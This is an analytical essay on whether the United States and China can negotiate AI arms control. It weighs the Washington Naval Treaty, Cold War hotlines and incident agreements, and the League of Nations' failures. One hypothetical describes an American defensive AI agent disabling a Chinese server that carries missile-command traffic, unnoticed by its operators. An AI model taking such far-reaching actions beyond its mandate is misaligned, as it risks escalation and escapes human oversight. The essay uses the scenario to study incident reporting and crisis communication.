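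For AI, a better measure than parity might be the time a country has to respond if its rival cheats. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause between two AI powers mathematically. In the model, both countries gain if both stop, but a country that stops alone is exposed. The agreement holds only as long as each country would still have time to answer a secret advance by the other. Even two equal countries can keep an agreement only if a cheater would need a long lead to gain a decisive advantage, because otherwise the victim would find out too late.

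The model also gives sceptics some support. Racing is still an equilibrium, so neither country gains by stopping first if each expects the other to race. A leader that slows enough for its rival to narrow the gap also has less time to respond later. The model therefore gives a clearer reason for American caution than McGuire's history does, though countries in it can sign without being equals.

### The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922

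The best historical test of McGuire's claim is the Washington Naval Treaty, which predates the nuclear age. The treaty set openly unequal limits on capital ships, and its parties included the United States and Japan, which later fought for control of the Pacific.

In 1921 Britain still had the largest navy, but the United States had much more industry and money. According to the U.S. Navy's history site, President Woodrow Wilson's 1919 proposal would have added more than 50 first-line ships and taken the American fleet past the British. Japan was also building a new fleet. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* describes a three-sided arms race, which Secretary of State Hughes interrupted by offering to stop building.

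According to the scholarly encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, the main elements of his plan were a ten-year ban on building capital ships, which meant scrapping those under construction, and a fixed ratio of 10:10:6 between the fleets of the United States, Britain and Japan. The final treaty added France and Italy and set a separate limit for aircraft carriers.

| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) | Capital ships as a share of the American limit |
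|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 | 100% |
| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 | 100% |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 | 60% |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 | 33% |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 | 33% |

The United States gave up the chance of clear naval supremacy by not outbuilding the others. It agreed to scrap 30 existing or planned capital ships, against 23 for Britain and 17 for Japan. The country could have afforded the lead that Hughes traded away, but perhaps would not have paid for it, since Congress disliked Wilson's programme and the new president, Warren Harding, found arms limitation popular with voters. Britain gave up a more tangible advantage, because it had been the leading naval power for more than a century and now accepted equality with the United States.

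Japan's planners wanted at least 70 percent of American naval strength, which they thought was the minimum needed to win a war in their own waters. In a telegram from late 1921, the U.S. State Department called the 10:6 ratio essential and gave the alternatives as "competition in production or stopping where we are". Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister, understood that Japan would lose such a competition and accepted 60 percent. According to *The US-Japan War Talks as seen in official documents*, an online exhibit by Japan's official archive, JACAR, he was thinking of the financial burden and of cooperation with the United States.

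Katō also asked for limits on Pacific bases in return. The treaty stopped the United States from building new fortifications or naval bases in Guam and the Philippines, and put a similar limit on British and Japanese islands. Without a major base nearby, an American fleet would have had to fight a long way from its supplies, so Japan could expect to be the stronger power in the western Pacific even with fewer ships. The 60 percent figure therefore makes the bargain look more unequal than it was.

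Many Japanese officers never accepted the ratio set by the 1922 treaty. Katō Hiroharu, the senior naval adviser in Washington, had argued for 70 percent, according to EBSCO's reference entry on the treaty. The treaty capped the size of cruisers but not their number, so the powers all built them, and in 1930 they met in London to limit them. Katō, by then chief of the naval staff, told his government that 70 percent was the minimum for national security. The cabinet settled for 60 percent in heavy cruisers and about 70 percent for smaller warships overall, and Katō then tried to appeal to the emperor, according to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*.

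At the next conference, Japan demanded the same upper limit as Britain and the United States. Both countries refused, and the Japanese delegation walked out on 15 January 1936. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, American and British leaders were sure they would win any new arms race, which gave them little reason to make concessions. The limits expired at the end of that year.

McGuire's claim covers only bilateral deals, and the naval agreement was a five-power treaty, but his reasoning about leaders and followers does not depend on there being only two countries. Japan accepted a lower limit because its navy minister thought that it could not win the race, which supports McGuire's view of the weaker side. But the United States, which was best placed to win, stopped and settled for equality with Britain, and that counts against his view of the stronger side.

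McGuire could reply that the United States was not yet the leader in 1921, or that equality between the two strongest navies counts as parity. Both replies are defensible, so whether the treaty fits McGuire's claim again depends on how the terms are defined. The treaty also shows the risk of a deal with a rival that thinks it has lost. Others in the Japanese government disputed Katō Tomosaburō's judgment, and he died in 1923. Japan left the treaty after officers who disagreed with him gained control of naval policy.

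### Extending the lead before negotiating

McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the Beijing summit of May 2026, compares three ways to change China's position. Washington could loosen its controls on chip exports, let China catch up and hope that it then kept an agreement. It could wait for an AI disaster to frighten Beijing. Or, as McGuire recommends, it could tighten the controls and extend its lead from about eight months to 18 or 24.

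The plan depends on China being short of chips. McGuire estimates that China would make only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026, but Chinese companies could also smuggle American chips, buy them through other countries or rent them over the internet. He wants Washington to close those routes. If China saw the gap widening quickly and felt threatened by American AI, it would welcome a treaty that put even modest limits on the United States. It would also be more likely to comply, for fear that superior American AI would expose any cheating.

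The economics blog Noahpinion similarly argues, in *America is still beating China in the AI race*, that China is much more likely to cooperate on safety if the United States is comfortably ahead. In September 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow down but also wanted democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*.

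McGuire's history supports this strategy less than he suggests. Most of the treaties in it were signed at parity, and only the late Cold War ones were signed by a rival that thought it was losing. If the record is a guide, rivals more often reached a treaty after the weaker side caught up. McGuire rejects that path because he thinks a China with equal AI would be dangerous. That is a serious reason, but it rests on his judgment of China rather than on the history of arms control.

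The Soviet Union also reacted badly to being behind. After it backed down in the Cuban missile crisis, it expanded its arsenal from a few dozen intercontinental missiles to about 1,500 within ten years, and the SALT talks began only when it was close to matching the United States. Pressing the American advantage in the 1960s would have meant a longer race before any treaty. The Soviet economy was in serious trouble by the late 1980s, but it wasn't in the 1960s, and China's isn't now.

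Another difficulty with this strategy is that, according to McGuire, leading Chinese military strategists see arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and they blame Soviet concessions for weakening the Soviet Union. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates*, a 2026 podcast, he says that China sees arms control as something Washington did to the Soviets to make them lose the Cold War. Officials who believe this would be especially reluctant to sign from a position like Gorbachev's, because that would repeat what Chinese strategists consider a historic mistake.

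Sebastian Mallaby, who hosts the podcast, argues that the chip controls also made it hard for Washington to treat terrorists and rogue states as the main danger and ask China to help keep advanced AI from them. On a recent trip, he found Chinese academics and company heads debating how to keep AI under human control. McGuire replies that the Biden administration considered seeking China's help and decided that China would not cooperate in good faith, and that managing AI jointly would be much riskier than having a large American lead.

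Some sceptics reject negotiation at any stage. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, equipment and expertise for as long as they can. They argue that China favours AI arms control because it is behind, since the United States would obey the rules while China cheated and caught up. McGuire thinks China will refuse limits because it is behind. The two accounts may concern different treaties, since a country that expected to cheat would sign a treaty that it would refuse if it meant to comply. Even so, they show that the size of the gap alone is a poor guide to whether China would sign.

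### Trading away the threat

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein accept that Washington needs leverage but would use it differently. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), they start from the view that China will never agree to a deal that makes it permanently second. They therefore want the United States to threaten to throttle China's AI progress to get an agreement on pacing, in which both countries slow down.

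Washington must be willing to drop a threat it means to trade away, whereas McGuire would keep export controls out of the talks and negotiate after the controls have worked. The Trump administration is closer to McGuire on this point. In September the US trade representative said that national security export controls were "off the table" in that month's trade talks, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026).

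Past negotiations support building a threat to trade away more than they support a long campaign to extend a lead. Hughes offered to cancel ships that the United States had started to build, and his rivals agreed to limits within three months. In 1979 NATO decided to deploy new missiles in Europe while offering to negotiate about them. The INF Treaty removed those missiles along with the Soviet ones, but it took eight years to reach, and the Soviet Union walked out of talks in 1983 when the first NATO missiles arrived. The Soviet Union also knew what it would get for its own missiles, whereas China would have to believe that Washington would relax its controls after a deal, even though many American politicians want to tighten them regardless.

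### Chinese objections

Chinese commentators accept part of the Cold War comparison. The director of a cyberspace governance institute at Fudan University wrote in Global Times, a state-run newspaper, that the superpowers had shared an interest in preventing human annihilation, and that the principle of reciprocal constraints still applied. But he warned that Washington could use the language of arms control to disguise one-sided limits and "entrench existing technological disparities in international rules".

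That accurately describes what McGuire wants from a treaty, since he hopes to preserve the American lead. Developing countries made a similar complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though most of them signed it.

The Fudan director also describes how pressure could fail. China responds to restrictions by building up its own technology, and Washington treats the new technology as a threat and adds more restrictions. He proposes instead that the two countries report incidents, test whether AI agents exceed their permissions, set up emergency channels and keep humans in control of critical systems. None of these measures would require China to stop developing more capable AI. A follower that wants to keep the right to catch up would likely make such a proposal, so McGuire could reasonably cite it as evidence for his view.

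### Whether pressure works

American pressure has so far neither produced a Chinese offer to limit AI development nor prevented talks. China agreed to a dialogue on AI risks in September 2026, while most of the controls were still in place. In November, just before President Trump left for Asia, where he was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen, his administration issued a rule on overseas data centres that supply computing power to Chinese companies, according to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*. VOA reported that the meeting still took place.

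The evidence that pressure has encouraged Chinese self-reliance is stronger. The Korea Times reports that Chinese suppliers were on course to take nearly 80 percent of the country's AI server market in 2026, while the foreign share fell from 34 percent to 21 percent. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the newspaper that Beijing had grown more confident in its own chips. Xi regularly raised export controls with President Biden, but neither government's account of the September summit mentioned them. If China minds the controls less, Washington can expect fewer concessions in return for offering to lift them.

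A high market share doesn't show that Chinese companies have enough chips, because Washington has excluded the best foreign products from that market. McGuire's 2 percent estimate implies that they have far too few. But the shortage has not yet widened the gap between American and Chinese models. McGuire put the gap at eight months in the spring and at six months to a year in September, and NDTV reports that China has steadily narrowed it.

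McGuire blames the loopholes, and he may be right. Until November, Chinese developers could legally rent American chips in data centres abroad, so no one has yet tested the strict policy he recommends. Washington may not adopt it, because China can retaliate by restricting rare earths, which American manufacturers need for missiles and drones. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026), Rhodium Group considers a middle path more likely than strict enforcement or trading the controls away.

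Even a successful campaign would take a long time. If Chinese developers advanced at half the American pace from now on, it would take 20 months for an eight-month gap to widen to 18 months, and 32 months for it to widen to 24. McGuire's negotiations would start in August 2029 if they waited for a 24-month gap.

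## The case for starting with hotlines, notifications and other modest measures

An AI accident could set the United States against China well before 2029, and some experts would rather prepare for that now than wait for a treaty. Erica Lonergan, a political scientist writing in War on the Rocks in November 2026, argues that AI is poorly suited to arms control but reasonably suited to confidence-building measures. Neither government wants a war that starts because a machine malfunctioned or someone misread what it did, and both can work to prevent one while they continue to compete.

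Besides the difficulty of detecting cheating, she argues against limits because no one yet knows how much military advantage AI will bring. A government that accepted a limit today might be giving up a decisive advantage. Members of an unofficial US–China dialogue, which the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run since 2019, take a similar position in Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. One of them, the former Pentagon official Colin Kahl, points out that a drone with AI looks much like one without it. Inspections thorough enough to tell them apart could expose military secrets.

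Perry World House starts from nuclear weapons instead. It doubts that a treaty system built for two superpowers can work for three, and considers AI in nuclear forces one of the more promising subjects for new agreements. It is also less worried than Lonergan about the pace of change, because armed forces take years to absorb a new technology. That is a good reply for rules on military use, but it doesn't help a cap on frontier AI, where the pace depends on the companies that train the models.

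### What the Cold War measures achieved

The hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in June 1963 was a teleprinter link rather than a telephone, because both governments thought speech was easier to misinterpret. Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* describes a telegraph cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. Each government had to keep its own end running and deliver messages promptly to its leader. Leaders wrote in their own languages, and the receiving side translated.

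The first substantive hotline message came on 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours, according to the US State Department's *Editorial Note*. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, asked President Johnson to press Israel to stop fighting. Johnson answered at 8:57 that morning, according to the archive's note to Kosygin's *Original hotline message* (1967). That was about 70 minutes after the time on the Soviet message. They exchanged 20 messages in six days.

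The hotline probably helped most on 8 June, after Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship. The United States sent carrier aircraft towards the ship, and Johnson used the hotline to tell Kosygin why. Soviet warships were following the American fleet, so Moscow could compare his explanation with what its sailors saw. Two days later Kosygin used the hotline to threaten military action if Israel did not halt its advance in Syria, and Johnson moved the fleet closer to the Syrian coast. *The Soviet Use of the Hotline in the Six Day War* notes that both leaders later praised the link, but that no scholar had yet examined whether it deserved the praise.

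Both governments used the hotline again in the 1973 Arab–Israeli war. But when Leonid Brezhnev threatened on 24 October to send Soviet troops to Egypt, he sent the message through the Soviet ambassador in Washington. The United States put its forces on worldwide alert that night and did not use the hotline to explain why. Leaders who want to frighten a rival have little reason to use a hotline to clear up the rival's uncertainty.

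The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement dealt with a more routine danger. American and Soviet warships often harassed each other, and in May 1967 an American destroyer collided with two Soviet ships in two days. The agreement required captains to keep clear of each other, signal their intentions and not aim guns or missiles in mock attacks. The two navies met every year to review complaints, and kept doing so after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Dangerous encounters became less common, though the agreement did not limit how many ships either navy could have or where they could sail. It also could not stop deliberate collisions, such as in 1988, when Soviet ships rammed two American warships in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed.

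On land, governments feared that a large exercise might hide preparations for an invasion. Under the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, European and North American governments agreed to give 21 days' notice of exercises with more than 25,000 troops. A 1986 agreement in Stockholm lengthened the notice to 42 days, lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops and let foreign inspectors check compliance. The Vienna Document, first adopted in 1990 and last updated in 2011, added a yearly exchange of information about forces and military budgets.

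In February 2022 Ukraine used the Vienna Document to ask Russia to explain the troops on its border, and Russia did not answer. It invaded that month, and in 2023 it stopped sharing information about its forces. The document did not deter the attack. Lonergan makes the smaller claim that a broken expectation can serve as an early warning, as Russia's silence did.

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the superpowers agreed to set up in 1987, handle more routine traffic. Staff in Washington and Moscow exchange standard notices of events such as missile tests, so leaders need not get involved. In 2013 the two governments extended the centres' work to cyber incidents. Lonergan recounts that President Obama sent Vladimir Putin a warning about election interference on 31 October 2016. By then Russian hackers had been stealing and leaking emails for months, and the election was eight days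 away.

### The AI versions

American and Chinese leaders have put only one AI measure of this kind in writing in any detail. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, writes in Mint that this sentence took more than a year to negotiate, because Chinese officials distrust American proposals for reducing risk and because agreeing would show a difference between China and Russia, which had opposed similar wording elsewhere.

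The sentence addressed a real suspicion. According to Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years*, defence officials in both capitals had earlier been almost convinced that the other country was putting AI on or near the nuclear button. But the promise is not legally binding, and neither government can check whether the other is keeping it. It also doesn't cover the AI systems that tell leaders what is happening. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that such systems could give leaders false confidence in their information. A president could make the launch decision personally, as the statement requires, but base it on a false report of an attack from software.

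Four of the five main nuclear powers have endorsed "human control", but participants at a workshop described in the Federation of American Scientists' *AI x Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025) found no agreement on what it requires in practice. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University distinguishes systems in which a person must approve each action from those in which a person only supervises and can step in. He adds that in many systems of both kinds the human role is a formality. An officer has only nominal control, for example, if they have 20 seconds to approve a machine's recommendation and cannot see the evidence for it.

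In nuclear practice, according to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”*, people have checked and analysed the warning data as well as making the launch decision. A definition based on this older, stricter practice would at least rule out the case of the officer with 20 seconds.

Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants Washington and Beijing to agree on a definition, so that they do not use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy. In *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, he also writes that this needs more research on the systems armed forces actually use. The Brookings–Tsinghua group had the same difficulty early on, and its American and Chinese teams responded by writing parallel glossaries (Brookings, 2025). The glossaries can show negotiators where they disagree, but someone still has to choose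 between the definitions.

The unwritten understanding of November 2026 has the same problem. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it by saying that "no major military operation" should start without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He did not define "major" or "involved".

Jiang and Melanie Sisson, a senior fellow at Brookings, published more specific proposals in September 2026. The Straits Times describes them in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Sisson would let only humans start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI from attacking nuclear command systems on its own, and would add protections for energy, finance and healthcare. Neither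 government has endorsed these ideas. The table pairs some of the dialogue members' other proposals with the closest Cold War measures.

| Proposal | Proposed by | Closest Cold War measure |
|---|---|---|
| A military hotline for AI incidents | Jiang | The 1963 hotline |
| Human approval before any weapon is used in routine encounters at sea or in the air | Kahl | Incidents at Sea Agreement |
| Notice of exercises with drone swarms, and a report afterwards on safety lessons | Kahl | Helsinki Final Act and Vienna Document |
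| A shared list of AI failures and incidents, sorted by type | Kahl | The standard notices of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers |
| An exchange of methods for testing military AI, without the code | Kahl | No close parallel |

A rule requiring notice of exercises with autonomous drones would be harder to enforce than the original rule on troop exercises. Satellites can detect 25,000 troops gathering, but not whether software or a remote pilot is steering a drone. The new rule would work mainly between governments that already wanted to avoid surprises.

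### An accident in a command network

Suppose an American defensive AI agent is chasing hackers who have broken into a military network. It traces them to a server in China and disables the server. The same server carries messages to Chinese missile units, and several of the units drop out of contact.

Chinese commanders would have to ask whether this was the start of an attack, because an attacker would want to cut them off from their missiles. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and one fired from a nearby submarine takes less. The first hotline exchange in 1967 took more than twice as long as an intercontinental missile's flight.

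The Americans might not know anything had happened. Someone would have to notice what the agent had done, stop it and tell whoever operates the hotline. If the agent belonged to a private company, the company would also have to tell the government. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring their major AI companies to report serious incidents at home, and would then have to agree on when an incident is bad enough to tell the other country.

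Jiang's hotline would let Washington report quickly that the operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. China would need to know that the message was real, and Kahl proposes agreed checks on text and voice because AI can now imitate both. The harder problem is that a government planning a real attack would send the same message. Chinese officers would look for other evidence, such as whether the server came back online and whether American bombers and submarines were behaving normally. In 1967 Soviet sailors could watch the aircraft that Johnson was describing, but China would have no equally simple way to see that an AI agent had stopped.

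Sisson's rule that only humans may start such attacks could make this moment worse. If China believed that the United States followed the rule, it would be more likely to conclude that a person had ordered the disruption. The rule would still make accidents less likely, but it would need an agreed way to admit that a system had broken it.

With the roles reversed, the hotline might not work. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University points out that Chinese officials refused American calls when a suspected Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. She writes that no one in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leaders have decided how to respond, which may take days. If a Chinese agent disabled an American network, Washington would depend on those same officials for an explanation. China could reduce the problem by authorising duty officers in advance to send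 a bare factual notice, but that would go against the habits Freeman describes.

### Do modest measures lead to larger ones?

These measures will not satisfy anyone whose main fear is a superintelligence that no one can control, because governments could use a hotline to report a loss of control but not to prevent it. The Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, argued before the September summit that the two governments should discuss the pace of frontier development itself, since important groups may not take the issue seriously until a government does. But a cap on new training would not remove the danger in the example above, because today's models could already cause it. The two kinds of agreement address different risks, so a government worried about both risks would want both agreements.

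Talks on modest measures could also use up the time and political attention that harder bargaining needs. Lonergan herself warns that negotiating such measures can become an end in itself. The year spent on one sentence about nuclear weapons suggests that even small agreements take a lot of time and effort. In February 2026 the United States and China declined to sign a declaration on military AI that 35 other countries accepted, according to RealClearWire's *The Summit Trump Should Schedule After Beijing* (2026).

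But small talks can displace a larger bargain only if one is available. VOA reports that McGuire told a panel the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship can bear. Brookings judged in July that even agreed red lines on AI-enabled cyber operations were too much to expect from the next round. As long as that remains true, the incident channel, which the two governments were still developing in November, is not taking the place of a treaty. The objection would become serious if either government showed it was ready to discuss limits.

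The historical sequence offers less support for starting with modest measures than it first appears to. The hotline agreement came less than seven weeks before the Limited Test Ban Treaty, but both followed the Cuban Missile Crisis, so the hotline need not have caused the treaty. In 1971, talks on a larger treaty led to modest measures. The SALT negotiators produced an agreement on preventing accidental nuclear war, and another to modernise the hotline, while they were still working on missile limits. The Incidents at Sea Agreement was signed at the same Moscow summit as SALT I, one day earlier.

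The Stockholm agreement of 1986 is the best evidence that a confidence-building measure can prepare the way for arms control. The Soviet Union agreed to inspections of military activity on its own territory, with no right to refuse them. American officers inspected an exercise near Minsk in August 1987, and that December the superpowers signed the INF Treaty, which provided for far more intrusive inspections. Gorbachev's change of policy probably explains both agreements, but the earlier one gave the two militaries some practice with inspections. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers also helped in a practical way, by later carrying the notifications that the INF and START treaties required, including more than 25,000 under New START.

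India and Pakistan have never agreed to limit their nuclear arsenals, but they have taken more modest steps. Their armies' operations chiefs have had a hotline for decades. The two governments agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and in 2005 to give notice of ballistic missile tests. In May 2025, after four days of fighting, the operations chiefs agreed by telephone to stop.

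## Why the League of Nations failed

The founders of the League of Nations designed it to restrain governments that wanted war. In the League's constitution, the Covenant of 1919, members promised to submit their disputes to a third party and to punish any member that went to war without doing so.

### What the Covenant required

Every member had one vote in the Assembly. A smaller Council, whose first permanent members were Britain, France, Italy and Japan, handled most crises. Article 5 of *The Covenant of the League of Nations* required every member at the meeting to agree to most decisions. The main exception was for reports on disputes under Article 15, where the votes of the states involved did not count.

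Article 8 committed members to reduce their arms "to the lowest point consistent with national safety". The Council would draw up the plans, but each government could refuse them. Under Article 10, members promised to protect one another's territory from outside attack, but the Council could only "advise upon the means" of doing so.

Under Article 16 of the Covenant, a member that went to war in breach of its promises was automatically considered to have committed an act of war against all the other members, which had to cut off trade and finance with it immediately. But the Covenant did not ban all war. Before going to war, a government had to submit its dispute to judges, arbitrators or the Council and wait three months after the decision. If the Council members outside the dispute could not agree on a report, the parties could lawfully fight.

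| What should have followed an attack | Article | Who could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| A member asks for a Council meeting | 11 | No one; the Secretary-General had to call it |
| The Council tells the attacker to withdraw | 11 | Any Council member, including the attacker |
| The Council investigates and agrees on a report within six months | 12 and 15 | Any Council member outside the dispute |
| Members find that the attacker has broken the Covenant | 16 | Each member, for itself |
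| Members cut off trade and finance | 16 | The main trading and naval powers, and suppliers outside the League |
| Members send forces | 16 | The few states with forces to send; the Council could only recommend |

Members began to loosen these duties almost at once. In 1921 the Assembly resolved that each government should judge for itself whether another had broken the Covenant. It also proposed an amendment that would have let the Council postpone sanctions for particular members, but too few governments ratified it, according to the US State Department's *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)*. In 1923 Canada asked for a similar reading of Article 10, which would let each government decide whether to send troops. Persia's lone vote against the resolution defeated it, but most governments followed Canada's reading anyway.

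The threat of League sanctions was effective against small states. *The League of Nations* (Maiolo and Robson, 2025) recounts how it led Yugoslavia to abandon an invasion of Albania in 1921 and Greece to back down from a war with Bulgaria in 1925. But when Italy bombarded and occupied the Greek island of Corfu in 1923, the great powers settled the matter outside the League, and Greece had to pay Italy.

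### The American refusal

President Woodrow Wilson did more than anyone to create the League, but the United States never joined. The League's Covenant was part of the Treaty of Versailles, which needed approval from two-thirds of the Senate. About a dozen senators opposed the League in any form. A larger group followed Henry Cabot Lodge, the Republican majority leader, who would accept it with conditions.

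Lodge (1919), in *The Senate and the League of Nations*, set out 14 conditions for ratifying the treaty, called reservations. The most important was that the United States would have no obligation to defend another country under Article 10 unless Congress voted for it in that case. Another let the United States exceed any agreed arms limit if it was at war or threatened with invasion. Wilson wrote to a Democratic senator that the ratification resolution containing these reservations amounted to "the nullification of the treaty", and he urged the treaty's supporters to vote against the resolution.

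Senator William Borah, who wanted no League at all, thought the reservations would not protect Congress. He argued that once an American delegate in Geneva had voted for a course that required troops, Congress would keep only a "bare technical right to refuse" and would not dare use it. He also objected that a few empires would rule half the world's people by force and that the United States would become their partner.

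The United States Senate's *The Senate and the League of Nations* records that the Senate rejected the treaty on 19 November 1919, by 39 votes to 55 with the reservations and by 38 to 53 without them. On 19 March 1920 the Senate voted again on the treaty with reservations, and the result was 49 to 35 in favor, short of the two-thirds required. The Hokitika Guardian's *Ratification Defeated* (1920) reported that 23 of the opponents were Democrats, most of whom were following Wilson's instructions. If seven of them had changed sides, the treaty would have had exactly two-thirds.

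The Council on Foreign Relations' *Senate Rejection of the Treaty of Versailles* concludes that a compromise would probably have passed, and notes that Britain and France had indicated they would accept Lodge's terms. The United States would then have joined the League, but with no duty to fight for any other country.

The Senate's decision also hurt France. Wilson and the British prime minister had promised to defend France against Germany if the French gave up their plan to detach the Rhineland, the German region along their border. The Senate never approved the American promise, and the British one lapsed with it.

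### Manchuria, 1931 to 1933

On 18 September 1931, Japanese officers guarding a railway in Manchuria, in north-eastern China, set off a bomb on the line, blamed Chinese soldiers and used the incident to seize the city of Mukden. The government in Tokyo had not ordered the attack but did not reverse it.

China appealed to the League three days later under Article 11, which gave Japan a veto. On 24 October, 13 Council members voted for Japan to withdraw its troops within about three weeks. Japan voted against, so the resolution had no legal force. In December the Council agreed, with Japan's consent, to send a commission of inquiry under the Earl of Lytton, a British politician.

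Lytton's commission did not reach Manchuria until April 1932. By then the Japanese army had occupied most of the region and set up a client state called Manchukuo. The commission's report, published that October, rejected Japan's claim to have acted in self-defence and proposed an autonomous Manchuria under Chinese sovereignty.

China had meanwhile moved its case to Article 15, under which Japan's vote did not count. On 24 February 1933, 17 months after the attack, the Assembly found against Japan, which cast the only opposing vote. Members agreed not to recognise Manchukuo, but they did not declare that Japan had gone to war in breach of the Covenant, so the duty to impose sanctions never arose. Their legal excuse was that neither China nor Japan had declared war.

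They also had practical reasons for caution. Only the British and American navies could have put serious pressure on Japan, and both would have had to operate far from their main bases. President Herbert Hoover opposed economic sanctions because he thought they would lead to war. On 27 March Japan announced that it would leave the League, complaining of the Assembly's "gross errors". It held Manchuria until 1945.

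### The Disarmament Conference, 1932 to 1934

In February 1932, while Japanese and Chinese troops were fighting in Shanghai, delegates met in Geneva to negotiate the general arms reductions promised in Article 8 of the League Covenant. The Treaty of Versailles had limited Germany to an army of 100,000 men and banned it from having tanks or an air force. The victors had told Germany that these limits would make it easier for everyone to disarm. Germany now demanded equality, which would require the others to reduce their forces or let Germany increase its own.

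France had about 40 million people and Germany about 65 million, with more industry. The French government feared that equal arms limits would leave France weaker in any long war, so it wanted a firm promise of British help first. Britain would not promise more than its 1925 guarantee of the Franco-German border. The French also proposed an armed force under the League. Maiolo and Robson write that French officials did not expect to get it, but hoped the proposal would push Britain and the United States towards a commitment.

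In December 1932 the main governments promised Germany "equality of rights in a system which would provide security for all nations". The wording included each side's demand but did not specify which would be met first. Hitler took power the following month. Britain then proposed that France and Germany each have a home army of 200,000 men, a level they would reach over several years, but the French wanted a trial period of inspections before Germany received any new weapons. On 14 October 1933, after Britain had backed a trial period, Germany left the disarmament conference, and five days later it gave notice that it would leave the League.

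The disarmament talks petered out in 1934, and Germany reintroduced conscription in March 1935. A deal may have been more likely early in 1932, when the German chancellor, Heinrich Brüning, was asking for much less than Hitler later would. But German officers had been secretly evading the Versailles limits for years, so French doubts about a deal were reasonable even then.

### Abyssinia, 1935 and 1936

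Italy invaded Ethiopia, then often called Abyssinia, on 3 October 1935. Both countries belonged to the League. The Council had been slow to act during months of open Italian preparations, but four days after the invasion it found that Italy had broken the Covenant. About fifty governments agreed to impose sanctions.

From 18 November 1935, League members banned arms sales and loans to Italy, all imports from it, and exports to it of rubber, tin, nickel, mules and several other goods. They did not ban exports of oil, coal or steel, which mattered far more to the Italian army.

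The official reason for leaving oil out of the sanctions was that countries outside the League could supply it. American law banned arms sales to both sides but not oil sales. The Roosevelt administration asked companies to hold back, but American oil shipments to Italy rose. In February 1936 a League committee of experts estimated that an oil embargo would take about three and a half months to work if the United States limited its exports to their normal level. On that estimate, an embargo imposed with the other sanctions would have left Italy short of oil in early March, two months before its troops reached the Ethiopian capital.

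Mussolini had signaled that he would treat an oil embargo as an act of war, and the British and French governments kept putting off a decision on one. According to Hitler's interpreter, Mussolini said in 1938 that such an embargo would have forced him out of Ethiopia within a week. He was probably exaggerating, since Italy had oil stocks, but he evidently feared an oil embargo more than other sanctions.

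Most of Italy's soldiers and supplies reached East Africa through the Suez Canal, which British troops guarded but Britain left open. An 1888 convention guaranteed passage to all ships even in wartime, but Article 20 of the Covenant cancelled members' conflicting obligations to each other, so lawyers could have argued for or against closing the canal. The bigger obstacle was that closing it would probably have meant war with Italy. British naval chiefs expected to win but feared losing ships they might need against Japan, and France hoped to have Italy's army on its side against Germany.

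In December 1935 the British and French foreign ministers, Samuel Hoare and Pierre Laval, drafted a plan to give Italy territory or economic control in about two-thirds of Ethiopia. Newspapers published it, and public anger forced Hoare to resign. In March 1936 German troops marched into the Rhineland, which made France even less willing to offend Mussolini. Italian forces, which had used mustard gas, took Addis Ababa on 5 May. League members lifted their sanctions on Italy on 15 July.

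### Would anything have changed the outcome?

In *Why did the League of Nations fail?*, Eloranta (2011) blames contradictions in the League's design. The League neither protected its members as an alliance would nor got them to disarm, and he concludes that it was "doomed from the outset to fail". The Disarmament Conference fits this account well, because France would not disarm without protection and the League could not provide any.

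The League's unanimity rule was a lesser cause of its failure. With majority voting, the Council could have ordered Japan out of Manchuria in October 1931, but no government was ready to enforce the order. The rule barely hindered action over Ethiopia, and members still chose sanctions that Italy could survive. Better voting rules would have saved time but would not have changed either result.

Under the MIRI draft of an AI treaty, the United States and China could each block a finding against itself. The League's Covenant gave an accused state no such veto over a report under Article 15, but Japan left the League when it lost a vote on one. Removing the accused state's veto would make a finding possible, but would not by itself make a great power obey it.

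A more popular explanation is that the United States never joined. The historian Susan Pedersen told Shenk, in *Booked*, that the League was too closely tied to the victors of the First World War and suffered from the American absence. *Pro Bono Publico?*, Eloranta's statistical study of interwar military budgets, finds that the lack of clear American or British leadership destabilised the system and raised military spending.

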